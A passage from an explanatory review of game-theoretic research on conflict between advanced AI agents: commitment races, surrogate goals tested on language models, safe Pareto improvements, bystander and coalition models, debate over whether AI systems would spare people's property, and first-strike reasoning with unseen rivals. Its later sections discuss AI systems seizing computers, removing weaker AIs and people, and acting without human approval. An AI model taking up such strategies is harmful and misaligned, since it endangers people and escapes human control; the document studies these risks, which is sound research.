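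Developers could take this step before their systems met. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that they could build either separate, compatible systems or a single joint one. He prefers the joint system on altruistic grounds, but thinks developers have at least weak reasons to keep their systems separate. He also argues that leaving the problem to the AI systems themselves would be unsafe.

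### Why these abilities may come too late

Clifton and colleagues give three reasons why advanced AI agents might still fight over secrets or broken promises.

- **Competitive pressure.** Designing a more transparent successor takes time and computing power. An agent that spends a year on it may fall dangerously behind a rival that spends the year on becoming stronger.
- **Abilities in the wrong order.** Early AI systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect an opponent or design a successor. At that stage they may be little better than people at solving these problems.
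- **Limits of computation.** An agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that others could discover it only by running expensive simulations. It may also be hard to verify that the agent has disclosed everything relevant.

Competition and missing abilities are mainly dangers during a transition, while the limits of computation might be permanent. A limited gain in the ability to commit could also make matters worse, because it makes threats as well as promises more credible. In an earlier example, B could refuse to pay tribute because A would rather trade than carry out its threat. If A could bind itself to attack any victim that refused, B would have to take the threat seriously. Clifton and colleagues warn that agents might then threaten more often, and that total losses from conflict could rise.

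### Demands that cannot both be met

Even perfect commitment and complete openness about strength would not settle which bargain to choose. The two sides could still make incompatible commitments, which are binding demands that cannot all be met. In the original data-centre example, war is worth 0.6 to A and 0.15 to B, and both know this. Suppose each side can either stay flexible or bind itself, A to accept no less than 0.8 and B to concede no more than 0.65. If both stay flexible, they meet in the middle at 0.725.

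| | B stays flexible | B concedes at most 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | A gets 0.725, B gets 0.275 | A gets 0.65, B gets 0.35 |
| **A demands at least 0.8** | A gets 0.80, B gets 0.20 | War: A gets 0.60, B gets 0.15 |

This is a game of chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each agent does best by binding itself if the other stays flexible, and by staying flexible if the other has bound itself. If neither can see what the other has done, each binds itself whenever it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to be flexible. So if each puts that chance at 50%, both bind themselves and they fight.

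Agents can commit to incompatible demands even if they don't move at exactly the same moment. The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 research agenda gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has.

One safeguard is a commitment that lapses if it clashes with the other side's, but A may prefer a demand that it cannot withdraw. If B knew that A's demand for 0.8 would lapse in this way, B could safely bind itself and collect 0.35.

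Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that the ability to make binding commitments puts agents under pressure to commit as early as possible. In a game of chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins if the other sees it. An agent that stops to think about which commitments are wise may find that its rival has already committed and that its best response is to give in. All the agents would benefit if everyone thought for longer, but each gains by committing early, even though it knows less at that point.

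Good intentions may not prevent this. *The Commitment Races problem* gives an example in which two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies severely, but one counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could get from a deal. In the basic data-centre example, both give A 0.725. But suppose a quarter of the machines cannot be part of any deal, so A can get at most 0.75 without a war. The Nash solution still gives A 0.725, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it only about 0.69. If A follows the Nash standard and its opponent follows the other, A could demand 0.725, be punished for bullying, and end up in a war even though both sides consider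 themselves fair.

One objection is that a very intelligent agent would see this coming. Kokotajlo replies that agents have an incentive to commit before they are wise enough to see it. Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that an AI could make a drastic commitment just by altering its code, and might be harder to retaliate against than a person. He is unsure how serious the problem is.

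His argument also assumes that an agent gives in once it learns that a rival has committed first. If A were known to ignore commitments made to exploit it, B would gain nothing by racing to commit first. But this policy is also a commitment, and it deters B only if B learns of it before making its own.

### Surrogate goals

Even if agents can't always avoid a clash of commitments, they may be able to make it less harmful. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the agent's owner values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in 2017.

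*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates surrogate goals with two business rivals. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob instructs the AI agent that decides for him to treat Alice burning $100 as exactly as bad as the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same to carry out and is just as likely to work, but Bob is unharmed if his agent refuses and she burns the money.

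Suppose that the advertisements would cost Bob $500 and his agent refuses 40% of the time. The surrogate goal then saves him $200 on average, and Alice is no worse off. Bob does not have to judge how strong Alice's position is, which he would have to do if he offered her money to go away.

The proposal depends on Alice believing that Bob's agent has the new goal. Burnt money does not hurt Bob, so he is tempted to cheat by having his agent refuse threats to burn money more often, but Alice would then go back to threatening advertisements. Even if the agent treats both threats alike, Alice has no reason to switch to the harmless one. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests giving her a reason by making the agent slightly more responsive to the harmless threat. For example, the agent might give in as often to a threat to burn $95 as to a threat to spend $100 on advertisements.

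Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a surrogate goal in 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. They measured how closely a model's response to the money-burning threat matched its original response to the ordinary one. Explaining the goal in a prompt worked poorly. Training the model on examples worked much better, and so did a three-step procedure in which the model detects whether a message contains a surrogate threat, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and then responds to that version without seeing the original. Seeing the original might make the model less inclined to give in, because the surrogate threat is harmless.

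The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody made a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. But the procedure requires the model to rewrite threats, and GPT-3.5 refused so often that it gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

These were old models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and their only options were to give in or refuse. The experiment is good evidence that developers can give an agent this behaviour in simple cases. But it had no real threatener, so it could not test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and change its threats.

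### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. An ordinary compromise may not guarantee this. For example, if A and B are playing chicken and each is confident that the other will swerve, neither will accept an even split, because each expects to do better without it.

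An agreement to make clashes less harmful can also fail, because it can remove one side's reason to back down. Suppose A and B agree that if their demands in the data centre are incompatible, they will simulate the war and accept the result. A clash is then worth 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, since neither suffers the losses of a real war. But if A demands 0.8, B now has no reason to concede, because it would get only 0.2 instead of 0.3. If A had expected B to back down, the agreement would reduce A's share from 0.8 to 0.7, so A would refuse to sign it.

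Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this problem by improving all the outcomes in such a way that the incentives stay the same. In their example, A and B play chicken, but B has a third option, to concede, which gives A 8 and B nothing. B would never choose it, because swerving is always better for B. The agents commit themselves to a new game in which their choices are only symbols that determine what they will actually do:

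| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the new game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | A gets −9, B gets −9 | A gets −2, B gets −2 |
| **A dares, B swerves** | A gets 5, B gets 1 | A gets 5, B gets 3 |
| **A swerves, B dares** | A gets 1, B gets 5 | A gets 3, B gets 5 |
| **Both swerve** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If A chooses to dare and B to swerve in the new game, B actually concedes, and A pays B 3 out of its 8. If both choose to dare, they draw lots, with a 5/12 chance of a real crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the same risks are worth taking in both games. In either game, an agent should dare only if it thinks the other is more than 5/6 likely to swerve. So the agents should play the new game as they would have played the old one, and neither can end up with less.

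The proposal assumes that agents can make binding joint commitments, that they never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. It also requires a source of extra value, which in this example is the option to concede. Without that option, the agents could sell an outsider the right to a payment whenever both choose to dare. If both dared, they would avoid the real crash and pay the outsider the amount they had saved. They would keep the sale price whatever the outcome.

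Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting agents pay each other in randomly generated games made safe improvements much more common and larger than under earlier methods. But a game can have many safe improvements, and the agents may disagree about which to adopt. Payments tended to make this disagreement harder to resolve because they also let the agents shift gains from one to the other.

Agents must also be willing to join such arrangements. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, A demands half of the influence over a future AI system's values, while B demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. Both could keep these demands but agree that, if bargaining fails, each will try to take control without using the device. This helps both of them only if B would not raise its demand to 90% on learning that failure had become less dangerous. The Center therefore looks for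 strategies under which an agent demands the same whether or not its rival takes part. It also warns that developers could rule out such arrangements by accident, for instance by forbidding an AI to change its goals without human approval, even if a war had left no humans to give it.

### Bargaining without equilibrium

Most models in this literature assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, in which each correctly anticipates the other's strategy. Anthony DiGiovanni drops this assumption in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published in June 2026. His model has two phases, separated by the moment T when each agent first knows which program the other has committed to.

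Before T, an agent can commit to a complete program or only to some limits on it, such as never accepting less than half. It can also spend the time thinking or developing better ways to commit, and it can open or close the channels through which it would learn about the other's commitments. A can benefit from closing its channel because B has less reason to lock in a high demand if A will not hear of it in time to give way. But B may close its own channel for the same reason, and then both may commit without knowing what the other has committed to.

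After T, the programs bargain. Each reports its demands and what it will do if they fail to agree. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. If not, each does what it said it would do, which may mean war. A program can adjust its demands to the other program. For example, it might demand everything if it can prove that the other would eventually accept, and otherwise settle for no less than half.

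DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents have accurate beliefs about each other before T, which matters in the chicken example. War there is not an equilibrium, because either agent would have done better to stay flexible, given what the other did. But each agent's choice was reasonable given its 50% estimate. A model that allows only equilibria would exclude this kind of war, although it may be the kind that remains when agents have no secrets and can keep all their promises.

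The model is a framework for further work, so it does not estimate how often AI agents would fight. It assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that no agent has private information, which excludes the gamble over B's costs. DiGiovanni does not expect these omissions to change which remedies are most promising.

He also considers only two agents at a time and leaves out reputation. In the game of chicken, reputation gives an agent a reason to hold firm, because giving in to one locked-in demand may invite the same demand from everyone who hears about it. It also gives an agent a reason for restraint, since others may refuse to deal with one that locks in harsh demands.

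## Will other AI systems come to the victim's aid?

A victim that is too weak to resist or retaliate may still be safe if a bystander, meaning any other agent that could respond, would defend it. A bystander that trades with the victim has a reason to defend it. It may also fear that the attacker would grow stronger by winning. Suppose that A has 5 units of fighting strength, B has 3 and a bystander, C, has 6, and that each side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength in the fight. C would beat A with probability 6/11, or about 55%. If A first took over B's machines, it would have 8 units, and C's chance would fall to about 43%. If C fights alongside B instead, they win with probability 9/14, or about 64%.

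But helping lowers the helper's own payoff, and every agent that A threatens benefits from it, including those that do nothing. Suppose that one helper is enough to save B, that helping lowers the helper's payoff by 0.2, and that each bystander loses 0.5 if B falls. A lone bystander helps, but if there are two, each would rather leave it to the other. In the equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, each stays out 40% of the time, so nobody helps B 16% of the time. With ten bystanders, nobody helps 36% of the time. Bystanders that can talk to each other could avoid this by naming one helper, which would then lose more by staying out than by helping.

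A bystander might also join the attack for a share of the spoils, or it might think the quarrel doesn't concern it.

### Is the bystander next?

*First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models a bystander that would defend the victim if it knew it would be attacked next. The title alludes to the German pastor Martin Niemöller's lines about staying silent while the Nazis came for one group after another.

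In the model, A first decides whether to attack B. B then surrenders or fights. If B fights, C sees this and decides whether to help. If C stays out, A can attack C afterwards. C decides after B, so the two cannot fail to unite just because each is waiting for the other to move. C is the only bystander, so it cannot leave B's defense to someone else.

Suppose A attacks B, and C may be next. A victim loses 1 if it is conquered and 0.25 if it fights, whether or not it wins. A wins with probability 0.8 against one victim and 0.2 against two that fight together. A victim that fights alone loses 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05 on average, which is more than the 1 it loses by surrendering. If B and C both fight, each loses only 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 on average. B therefore fights only if it expects C to join. C joins if it thinks its chance of being next is above 0.45, and can stay out otherwise. This threshold,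 κ, is the loss from joint resistance divided by the loss from conquest.

To estimate its chance of being next, C has to work out why A attacked B. A would gain between 0 and 1 from conquering each victim, and it loses k with each attack. Only A knows the two gains, but everyone knows that B is the more valuable target. In the simplest case, two numbers between 0 and 1 are drawn independently, with every value equally likely. The larger is A's gain from conquering B, and the smaller is its gain from conquering C.

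If A expects B to surrender, it attacks whenever the larger amount is at least k, which has probability 1 − k². It goes on to attack C if the smaller amount is also at least k, which has probability (1 − k)². So once C has seen the attack on B, its chance of being next is

(1 − k)² / (1 − k²) = (1 − k)/(1 + k).

With k = 0.2, this chance is 0.67, which is above κ, so C joins, and B fights because it can count on help. With k = 0.5, the chance is 0.33, so C can stay out. B then surrenders, and A also conquers C one time in three.

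### Why a costly attack can reassure bystanders

In the second case, paradoxically, A suffers greater losses from attacking but goes unpunished. Greater losses discourage aggression, but they also make any attack that does happen look exceptional, since A must have had a strong reason to accept them, and that reason may apply only to B.

In the example, the two effects meet when the cost of an attack, k, is about 0.38. For k between 0.2 and 0.38, C would join B, so A never attacks. Even an attacker that valued both victims at 1 would expect to gain only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 from fighting them together, and the two attacks would cost it at least that much. Just above 0.38, C can stay out. If it does, the slightly higher cost of attack leaves both victims much less safe, because A attacks B 86% of the time and goes on to attack C 39% of the time.

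The same could happen among AI agents. If their operators punish attacks severely, a bystander that still sees an attack may conclude that the attacker had some special grievance. Penalties that apply to every attack would then deter some attackers, but bystanders would be less likely to help the victims of those that attack anyway.

However, a high cost makes it possible for A to divide its victims but does not guarantee it. At k = 0.5 there is also a collective-resistance equilibrium, in which C would join, B would fight, and A therefore never attacks. C would join because it would take an unexpected attack as a sign that A wanted both of them. This reading and the reassuring one are equally reasonable in the model, so the outcome depends on which one the victims share. Che and colleagues mostly assume that A gets the equilibrium it prefers. They also examine a mixed equilibrium, in which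 B and C resist together only some of the time, and find the same upward jump in attacks. They suggest that Russia may have miscalculated in 2022 by expecting other countries to treat Ukraine as a special case.

C's estimate of its chance of being attacked next also depends on how much it has in common with B. If A's gains from the two victims tend to rise and fall together, an attack on one is stronger evidence of danger to the other. Two copies of the same AI model, with the same abilities and security flaws, would have good reason to treat an attack on either as an attack on both. If A has an obvious reason to single out B, the attack is weaker evidence of danger to C. At k = 0.35, C's chance of being next is 48%, so it joins. If everyone knows that B also controls a data centre worth an extra 0.2 to A, the chance falls to 43%, and C can stay out.

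### Rhetoric, treaties and later victims

An attacker may try to persuade bystanders that its quarrel is only with the victim. In the model, the grievances A chooses to stress are a truthful signal of whether it values B much more than C. When k = 0.2, C normally estimates its danger at 0.67. If C learns that A gains over 0.5 more from B than from C, its estimate falls to 0.36, and it can stay out. Evidence that A values B and C about equally helps the victim. When k = 0.5, learning that the two gains differ by at most 0.1 raises C's estimate from 0.33 to 0.90.

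These results assume that the message is true. If A could lie without losing anything, C would learn nothing from its claim, as with the unproven announcements discussed earlier. An attacker might also hide its identity or blame someone else, which would give bystanders even less reliable information.

A bystander may also want to believe that it is safe. Che and colleagues model this wishful thinking by letting the bystander, C, lower its estimate of the chance that it will be attacked next and take comfort from the lower estimate. If C can halve its estimate and gives this comfort as much weight as its real prospects, it helps the victim only when the true chance is at least 0.6, compared with 0.45 without wishful thinking.

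Treaties can protect victims or leave them without allies. Suppose that C, to protect itself, signs a non-aggression treaty with A that imposes a penalty of 0.1 on either for fighting the other. With k = 0.2, an attack on C now costs A 0.3. C's chance of being next falls from 0.67 to 0.51, and the cost of joining B rises from 0.45 to 0.55, so C no longer joins B. Without the treaty, the alliance between B and C would have kept A from ever attacking. With the treaty, A attacks B 96% of the time and C 49% of the time.

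A collective-defence treaty between B and C has the opposite effect. With k = 0.5, C stays out because its expected loss is 0.33, compared with 0.45 if it joins. If the treaty imposed a penalty of more than 0.12 for abandoning B, C would join, and A would not attack. AI agents could make such a treaty binding by using the programs described earlier that read each other.

C may not help B if C has an ally of its own. If a fourth agent is certain to help C against a later attack, C expects to lose at most 0.45 by waiting. C would lose 0.45 now by joining B, and A may never attack C, so C waits. B then faces A alone, even though everybody else has an ally. This argument assumes that only two victims can fight together at a time, but Che and colleagues give an example in which C still waits when all three can.

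Historical examples of these results include the Munich Agreement of 1938 and the 1939 pact between Germany and the Soviet Union. These cases were chosen because they fit the results, so they show that the mechanism is plausible but don't test how common it is.

### Coalitions that protect a weak member

A weak agent may also be safe because its stronger neighbours need it as a counterweight. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models a group in which any set of members with more than half of the group's power can remove the others. Those who remain divide the spoils among fewer members, so each member wants the group to shrink as long as it is not removed itself. No member can make a binding promise to spare another later.

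If three agents have powers 3, 4 and 5, any two of them could remove the third. But if agents 4 and 5 removed agent 3, agent 5 would then remove agent 4, the weaker of the two. Agent 4 can foresee this, so it refuses to join. Agent 3 refuses to join either of the others for the same reason, since its stronger partner would remove it next. No pair forms, and all three agents survive.

If a fourth agent with power 10 joins them, it is stronger than any one of the others, but together they have 12. They can safely combine to remove it, because they know the three will be stable afterwards. The most powerful agent is therefore the only one that does not survive. If it had power 13, it could remove the other three by itself.

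The number of agents matters as well as their strength. If the agents are roughly equal in strength, a group of three is stable, but a group of four is not, because any three of them can remove the fourth and then stop. Groups of five and six shrink to three in the same way. A group of seven is stable because three agents are too few to remove the other four, and any majority that removed the rest would itself break up.

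Like the bystander in the earlier model, 4 protects 3 because it would otherwise be the next victim. But 4 can work this out from the powers alone, whereas the bystander has to guess intentions. 4 does need to look several steps ahead, and only experiments can show whether language-model agents do so.

The model also assumes that agents lose nothing by fighting and that removing an agent does not make the others more powerful. The second assumption is doubtful for AI agents, which could run on the computers they capture. Suppose that agents 4 and 5 remove 3 and divide its machines so that 4 gets two units of power and 5 gets one. Both then have 6, so neither can remove the other, and they no longer have a reason to spare 3.

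### Alliances and trade

Alliances are supposed to make clear who will defend whom, but allies can also attack together. Jackson and Nei (2014), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, ask which networks of alliances would last. In their model, a country can attack with any of its allies, and the victim's remaining allies defend it. Maintaining an alliance takes resources. A network is stable if no country can be successfully attacked, no two countries could make an attack succeed by forming a new alliance, and no country could safely drop any of its alliances.

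Suppose five equally strong agents form a ring, each allied with its two neighbours. Agent 3 can attack agent 1 with the help of its allies, agents 2 and 4. Agent 2 is also allied with agent 1, but it joins the attack for a share of the spoils. That leaves only agent 5 to defend agent 1, so the attackers win three to two.

If defence is 1.5 times as effective as attack, agents 1 and 5 can hold out. But then agents 3 and 5 can form a new alliance, and all four other agents can attack agent 1 together. Agent 1 is safe from that only if defence is at least four times as effective as attack, in which case it doesn't need allies and drops them to save resources. Jackson and Nei prove that the same difficulty arises for any three or more countries, however strong each one is, so without trade no network that contains any alliances is stable.

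Trade makes stable networks possible in two ways. Countries keep alliances they do not currently need for defence, because they also trade with those allies. And a country that attacks a trading partner loses the trade. Suppose all countries are equally strong and each does best with ten partners. If a partner's trade is worth more than a share of the spoils from conquering it, the network is stable as long as defence is at least 1.22 times as effective as attack. If the trade is worth less than that share, a network can still be stable when no two countries have more than one partner in common, because a victim's partners then cannot easily combine against it, but defence must be at least 1.375 times as effective as attack.

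Both results hold only if defence has an advantage over attack, which may not be true for AI agents. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attack may well be faster than defence in conflicts between AI systems.

The historical record fits the model. Countries had about 2.5 alliances each on average between 1816 and 1950, and 10.5 between 1951 and 2003. The chance that an alliance would still exist five years later rose from 70% up to 1950 to 95% afterwards. Wars per pair of countries fell by more than 90% after 1960, while trade grew rapidly. But over the same period incomes rose, democracy spread and some countries acquired nuclear weapons, and Jackson and Nei accept that the trends do not prove that trade caused the peace. They find that each additional trading partner is associated with about 8% lower odds of being at war, but this result is only weakly significant and loses significance when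 they control for fixed differences between countries.

Another possible arrangement is collective security, in which every country promises to punish any aggressor. Jackson and Nei doubt that this explains the long peace, because each country would have to trust the others to refuse a share of the spoils and carry out the punishment. Many small wars since 1945 have drawn no such response.

### Would AI systems protect people?

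If AI systems protect each other from attack, would they also protect people, or would they agree among themselves that attacks on people do not count?

Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, argues in *The case for AI property rights* that if AI systems could legally own property, they would have reason to protect people. He asks why the other 49 American states do not seize the roughly $1 trillion of wealth in Alaska, since they could amend the constitution to allow it and would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that everyone else would fear being next and stop working and investing. In his view, AI systems that owned property would reason the same way about seizing property from people. He cites the economic collapse in Russia after the Bolsheviks abolished most private property in 1918, though Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time.

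Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to spare people because the systems want to trade with them. Assadi's argument applies even in a future in which people do no work and live off what they own, because robbing them would still weaken the property rights that the AI systems depend on.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs could respect one another's property while ignoring people's. A farmer who takes eggs from his hens does not get a reputation as a thief, because nobody expects him to treat his neighbours like hens. Other AIs would likewise understand the difference between taking from people and taking from AIs, and they would gain by agreeing on it because there would be more for them to share.

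The dispute is about how much an AI bystander would learn about its own danger from an attack on people. C faced the same question in the model of Che and colleagues. The bystander might learn little if people are much easier to attack than it is. Suppose that attacking people costs 0.1 and attacking the bystander costs 0.5, with everything else as before. The bystander's chance of being next is then 25%, compared with 82% if attacking it also cost 0.1. People would also contribute less to a joint defence than another AI would, which raises the threshold κ. An AI nearly as weak as people has more reason to come to their aid but is less able to help.

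In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), Assadi imagines several grades of AI system, the weakest of which would see people lose everything and realise that it might be next. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objects that the AI systems could draw the line at usefulness, so that systems still doing useful work would be safe while people who produce nothing would not. Assadi replies that every AI system will probably become obsolete one day and be in the position people are in now, so it has a reason to oppose a rule that the useless lose their property. This reply works only if AI systems care about what happens to them after they stop being useful and expect newer systems to follow the precedent.

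Even AI systems that are sure of their own safety might hold back from robbing people if the weaker systems would respond with what Assadi calls a general strike. If the weaker systems do 40% of the work in the economy and fear of being next makes them an eighth less productive, output falls by 5%. Robbing people is then worthwhile only if their property yields more than 5% of output. But Filan points out that the strongest systems could also remove the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi answers that the weaker systems could threaten to destroy those computers first, and that some simple jobs would still be cheaper to give to small models.

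The coalition model offers people a different kind of protection, because a weaker AI system may need them as an ally. If two AI systems have powers 4 and 5 and people have power 2, the AI with power 4 needs people because the stronger AI could otherwise remove it. If people had power 0.5, they would be too weak to help, and the AI with power 5 could remove both. If there are three AI systems, with powers 3, 4 and 5, they are stable without people and can safely remove them. So mutual protection among AI systems can leave people out, even when every AI system is trying to avoid being the next victim.

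Another disagreement is about how AI systems would come to trust each other. If they rely on general rules and past behaviour, as people do, an AI that robs people may look dangerous to everyone. If Anyone Builds It expects them to rely instead on the mutual inspection and joint successors described earlier, so they would not need to judge another AI by how it treated people. People could not join this arrangement, because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. Assadi replies that neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the systems that run on them, and that one side could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. If he is right, less capable AI systems would have the same difficulty as people, and so more reason to prefer rules that protect everyone.

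Both sides appeal to how people have treated weaker groups. People do not recognise property rights in animals, but Assadi attributes this to animals' inability to understand an offer. He points out that Amazon doesn't take the property of a man who sells ice cream on a beach, though it is far more sophisticated than he is. But Amazon and the ice cream seller are subject to the same laws. Where there were no shared laws, as when British settlers reached Tasmania, the stronger side killed many of the inhabitants and took everything. Shared laws do not always protect the weaker group either. In the United States, white people had secure property rights for generations while slavery continued, and the visible difference between the two groups helped slave owners deny those rights to the people they enslaved without feeling less secure themselves.

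Filan's hardest case is that of pigs, which most people who expect powerful AI still eat, even though they might want to set a good example by sparing weaker creatures. Assadi answers that most people have never considered the risk of being treated the same way, whereas AI systems will know that stronger ones are coming. But Filan points out that most people who work on AI risk have considered it and still aren't vegetarians.

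Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI system becomes powerful enough to act alone, or if AI systems learn to coordinate perfectly. It works best if many different systems become more capable gradually, while working in the same companies and under the same laws as people. His case depends heavily on his personal estimate that there is only a 5–10% chance of a very rapid takeoff driven by AI systems improving their own software. He also concedes that AI systems would have far less reason to protect people who were attacking them, since such people would threaten the bystanders as well.

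## What changes when possible retaliators are unseen or the attacker cannot be identified?

In the models so far, the attacker knows every agent that could respond, and everyone else knows who the attacker is. Both assumptions may fail on an open network. Agents the attacker has never noticed may be watching, and a victim may find its files gone without knowing who deleted them.

### The argument for striking whatever one detects

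The best-known argument about hidden rivals comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), in which civilisations hide from one another across interstellar distances. A civilisation that detects another can't tell whether it is hostile. Messages take years to arrive, and a weak neighbour may become strong in the meantime. According to the argument, the civilisation should therefore strike at once. An AI agent that finds an unfamiliar agent on its network might reason the same way.

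This is the reciprocal fear of surprise attack described earlier, between two sides that can't talk. Karim Jebari and Andrea Asker (2024) object that a civilisation that detects one neighbour should suspect many more. Since none has attacked yet, something may be restraining them.

In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) examined sixteen treatments of the choice of whether to attack and found that ten assume a fixed set of players. He asks how much of their advice still holds with an "open roster", where no agent can know that its list of the others is complete. His examples include civilisations and open networks of autonomous agents.

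### How likely must an unseen agent be?

In Dam's model, agent A has located agent B, meaning A believes it could damage B by attacking. A can attack B, collaborate with it or do neither, and it keeps to its choice through a first step and n later steps. A wants only to survive, so it compares the three options by how many steps it can expect to reach. If nobody attacks A during a step, it survives that step with probability a.

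Suppose B is a known aggressor that will attack A in every later step for as long as B exists. Each of its attacks destroys A with probability 0.99, each of A's strikes destroys B with probability 0.9, and a is also 0.9. There are two later steps, so three in all. A exists in the first and has a 0.9 chance of reaching the second, whatever it does. If A strikes, it has about a 0.73 chance of reaching the third, so it exists for 2.63 steps on average. If it does nothing, its chance of reaching the third is below 1%, and the average is 1.91 steps. The advantage of striking, m, is therefore 0.72 steps.

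Now suppose that there are agents A has not seen. In the worst case for striking, they destroy B straight away whatever A does, and they attack A if it has struck but protect it if it hasn't. A then expects about 1.9 steps if it strikes and 2.8 if it does neither. In general, a rival course can gain at most a(n − 1) steps in this way, which is 0.9 in the example. If A gives this case a probability of w, striking is still better on average only if (1 − w)m is larger than w × a(n − 1). Dam's threshold follows from this comparison:

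w ≤ m/(m + a(n − 1)).

Suppose a course of action is best for A if no unseen agent attacks A, helps A or strikes B. It stays best, whatever else A believes, as long as the probability A gives to an unseen agent doing any of these things is no higher than a threshold. For the known aggressor, the threshold is 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9), or about 0.445.

The threshold is below one half for every course, because no course can start with a lead as large as a(n − 1). It also falls as A looks further ahead, from 0.398 over six later steps to 0.039 over two hundred for the strike on the known aggressor. A has a 10% chance of disappearing in every step even if nobody attacks it, so the advantage of striking never exceeds about 7.3 steps. But an unseen protector that kept A safe could add up to 179 steps over the two hundred.

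The argument for always striking first therefore depends on an assumption about unseen agents. Dam makes an exception for an agent that knows every other course would destroy it, since that agent has nothing to lose by striking.

### What the threshold does not show

The threshold protects A against the worst belief it could hold, but A's actual belief may be much less extreme. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that an unseen agent will attack it in the first later step, with an even chance of success, whether or not A strikes B. That is well above 0.445, but since the danger is the same either way, striking still gives A about half a step more on average.

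The result doesn't favour restraint either. Unseen agents might just as well protect agents that strike and attack those that don't, so a case for leaving B alone has to meet the same test. Dam writes that his results "recommend no course". If A has evidence that witnesses usually punish aggressors, that evidence is a reason not to attack, but the threshold alone is not.

The threshold for striking the known aggressor rises if A can rule out help from the unseen agents. It then stays near 0.47 however far ahead A looks. The threshold also rises if the unseen agents are too far away to respond quickly. Over six later steps, it is 0.768 if no response can take effect before the fifth. Distance protects civilisations in this way, but would do little to protect AI agents on one network, where a response could arrive in well under a second.

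Collaborating can be more robust than attacking or doing neither. Suppose B returns A's collaboration, and A no longer risks disappearing in later steps while the two work together. Over sixty later steps, A then expects to reach 55 of the 61 steps by collaborating and only about 10 by doing neither. The threshold is 0.459 in general, but 0.85 if A can rule out help from unseen agents, because an agent without help can't last nearly as long. The figure is so high because the example makes collaboration extremely valuable and assumes B is reliable.

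### How a strike can turn a stronger attacker away

A strike may even protect A from an unseen agent that has no reason to fear A. Suppose B is harmless, but two unseen agents are looking for targets and each can attack only once. The strong agent has already located A and would destroy it with probability 0.99. The weak agent would succeed with probability 0.1, and it will notice A only if A reveals itself by striking B.

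If A does nothing, the strong attacker expects 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 from attacking it, because there is a 10% chance that A will already have disappeared for other reasons. Another target is worth 0.847, so the strong attacker attacks A. If A strikes B, the weak attacker notices A and attacks it first. A is then less likely to be there when the strong attacker's blow would land, which lowers the value of attacking A to 0.803, so the strong attacker chooses another target. A now faces a 10% danger instead of a 99% one, and over seven steps it expects to reach 4.87 of them instead of 1.97.

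Dam calls this displacement. It differs from deterrence because A threatens nobody and the strong attacker finds a better target. The example works only if that other target is worth between 0.803 and 0.891, and A could not plan on displacement because it had seen neither attacker. But the example shows that unseen agents can respond to a strike in a way that helps the striker, even when they are all hostile.

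### Suspicion of one agent shelters the others

A victim has to know who attacked it before it can retaliate. Identifying the attacker, called attribution, is often uncertain for attacks on computer systems. In the raiding game described earlier, an agent that faced permanent retaliation did not raid if its discount factor, δ, was at least 0.5. That threshold rises to 2/3 if the victim identifies the raider only half the time and otherwise does not retaliate, and to about 0.91 if it identifies the raider one time in ten.

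This calculation treats each attacker separately. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that attackers also affect one another by changing whom the defender suspects. In its model, several agents may attack a defender, which receives an uncertain signal of whether anyone attacked and who it was. The defender gains by retaliating against the culprit and loses by retaliating against an innocent agent, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough that an agent is guilty.

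Suppose that only A and C could attack B, that B's evidence points to the real attacker two-thirds of the time, and that B retaliates only if it is at least 60% sure who attacked. If A and C attack equally often, evidence against A is right two-thirds of the time, so B retaliates. If C starts attacking twice as often as A, evidence against A is right only half the time, because more of the attacks that seem to come from A really come from C. B then stops retaliating against A, even when A did attack.

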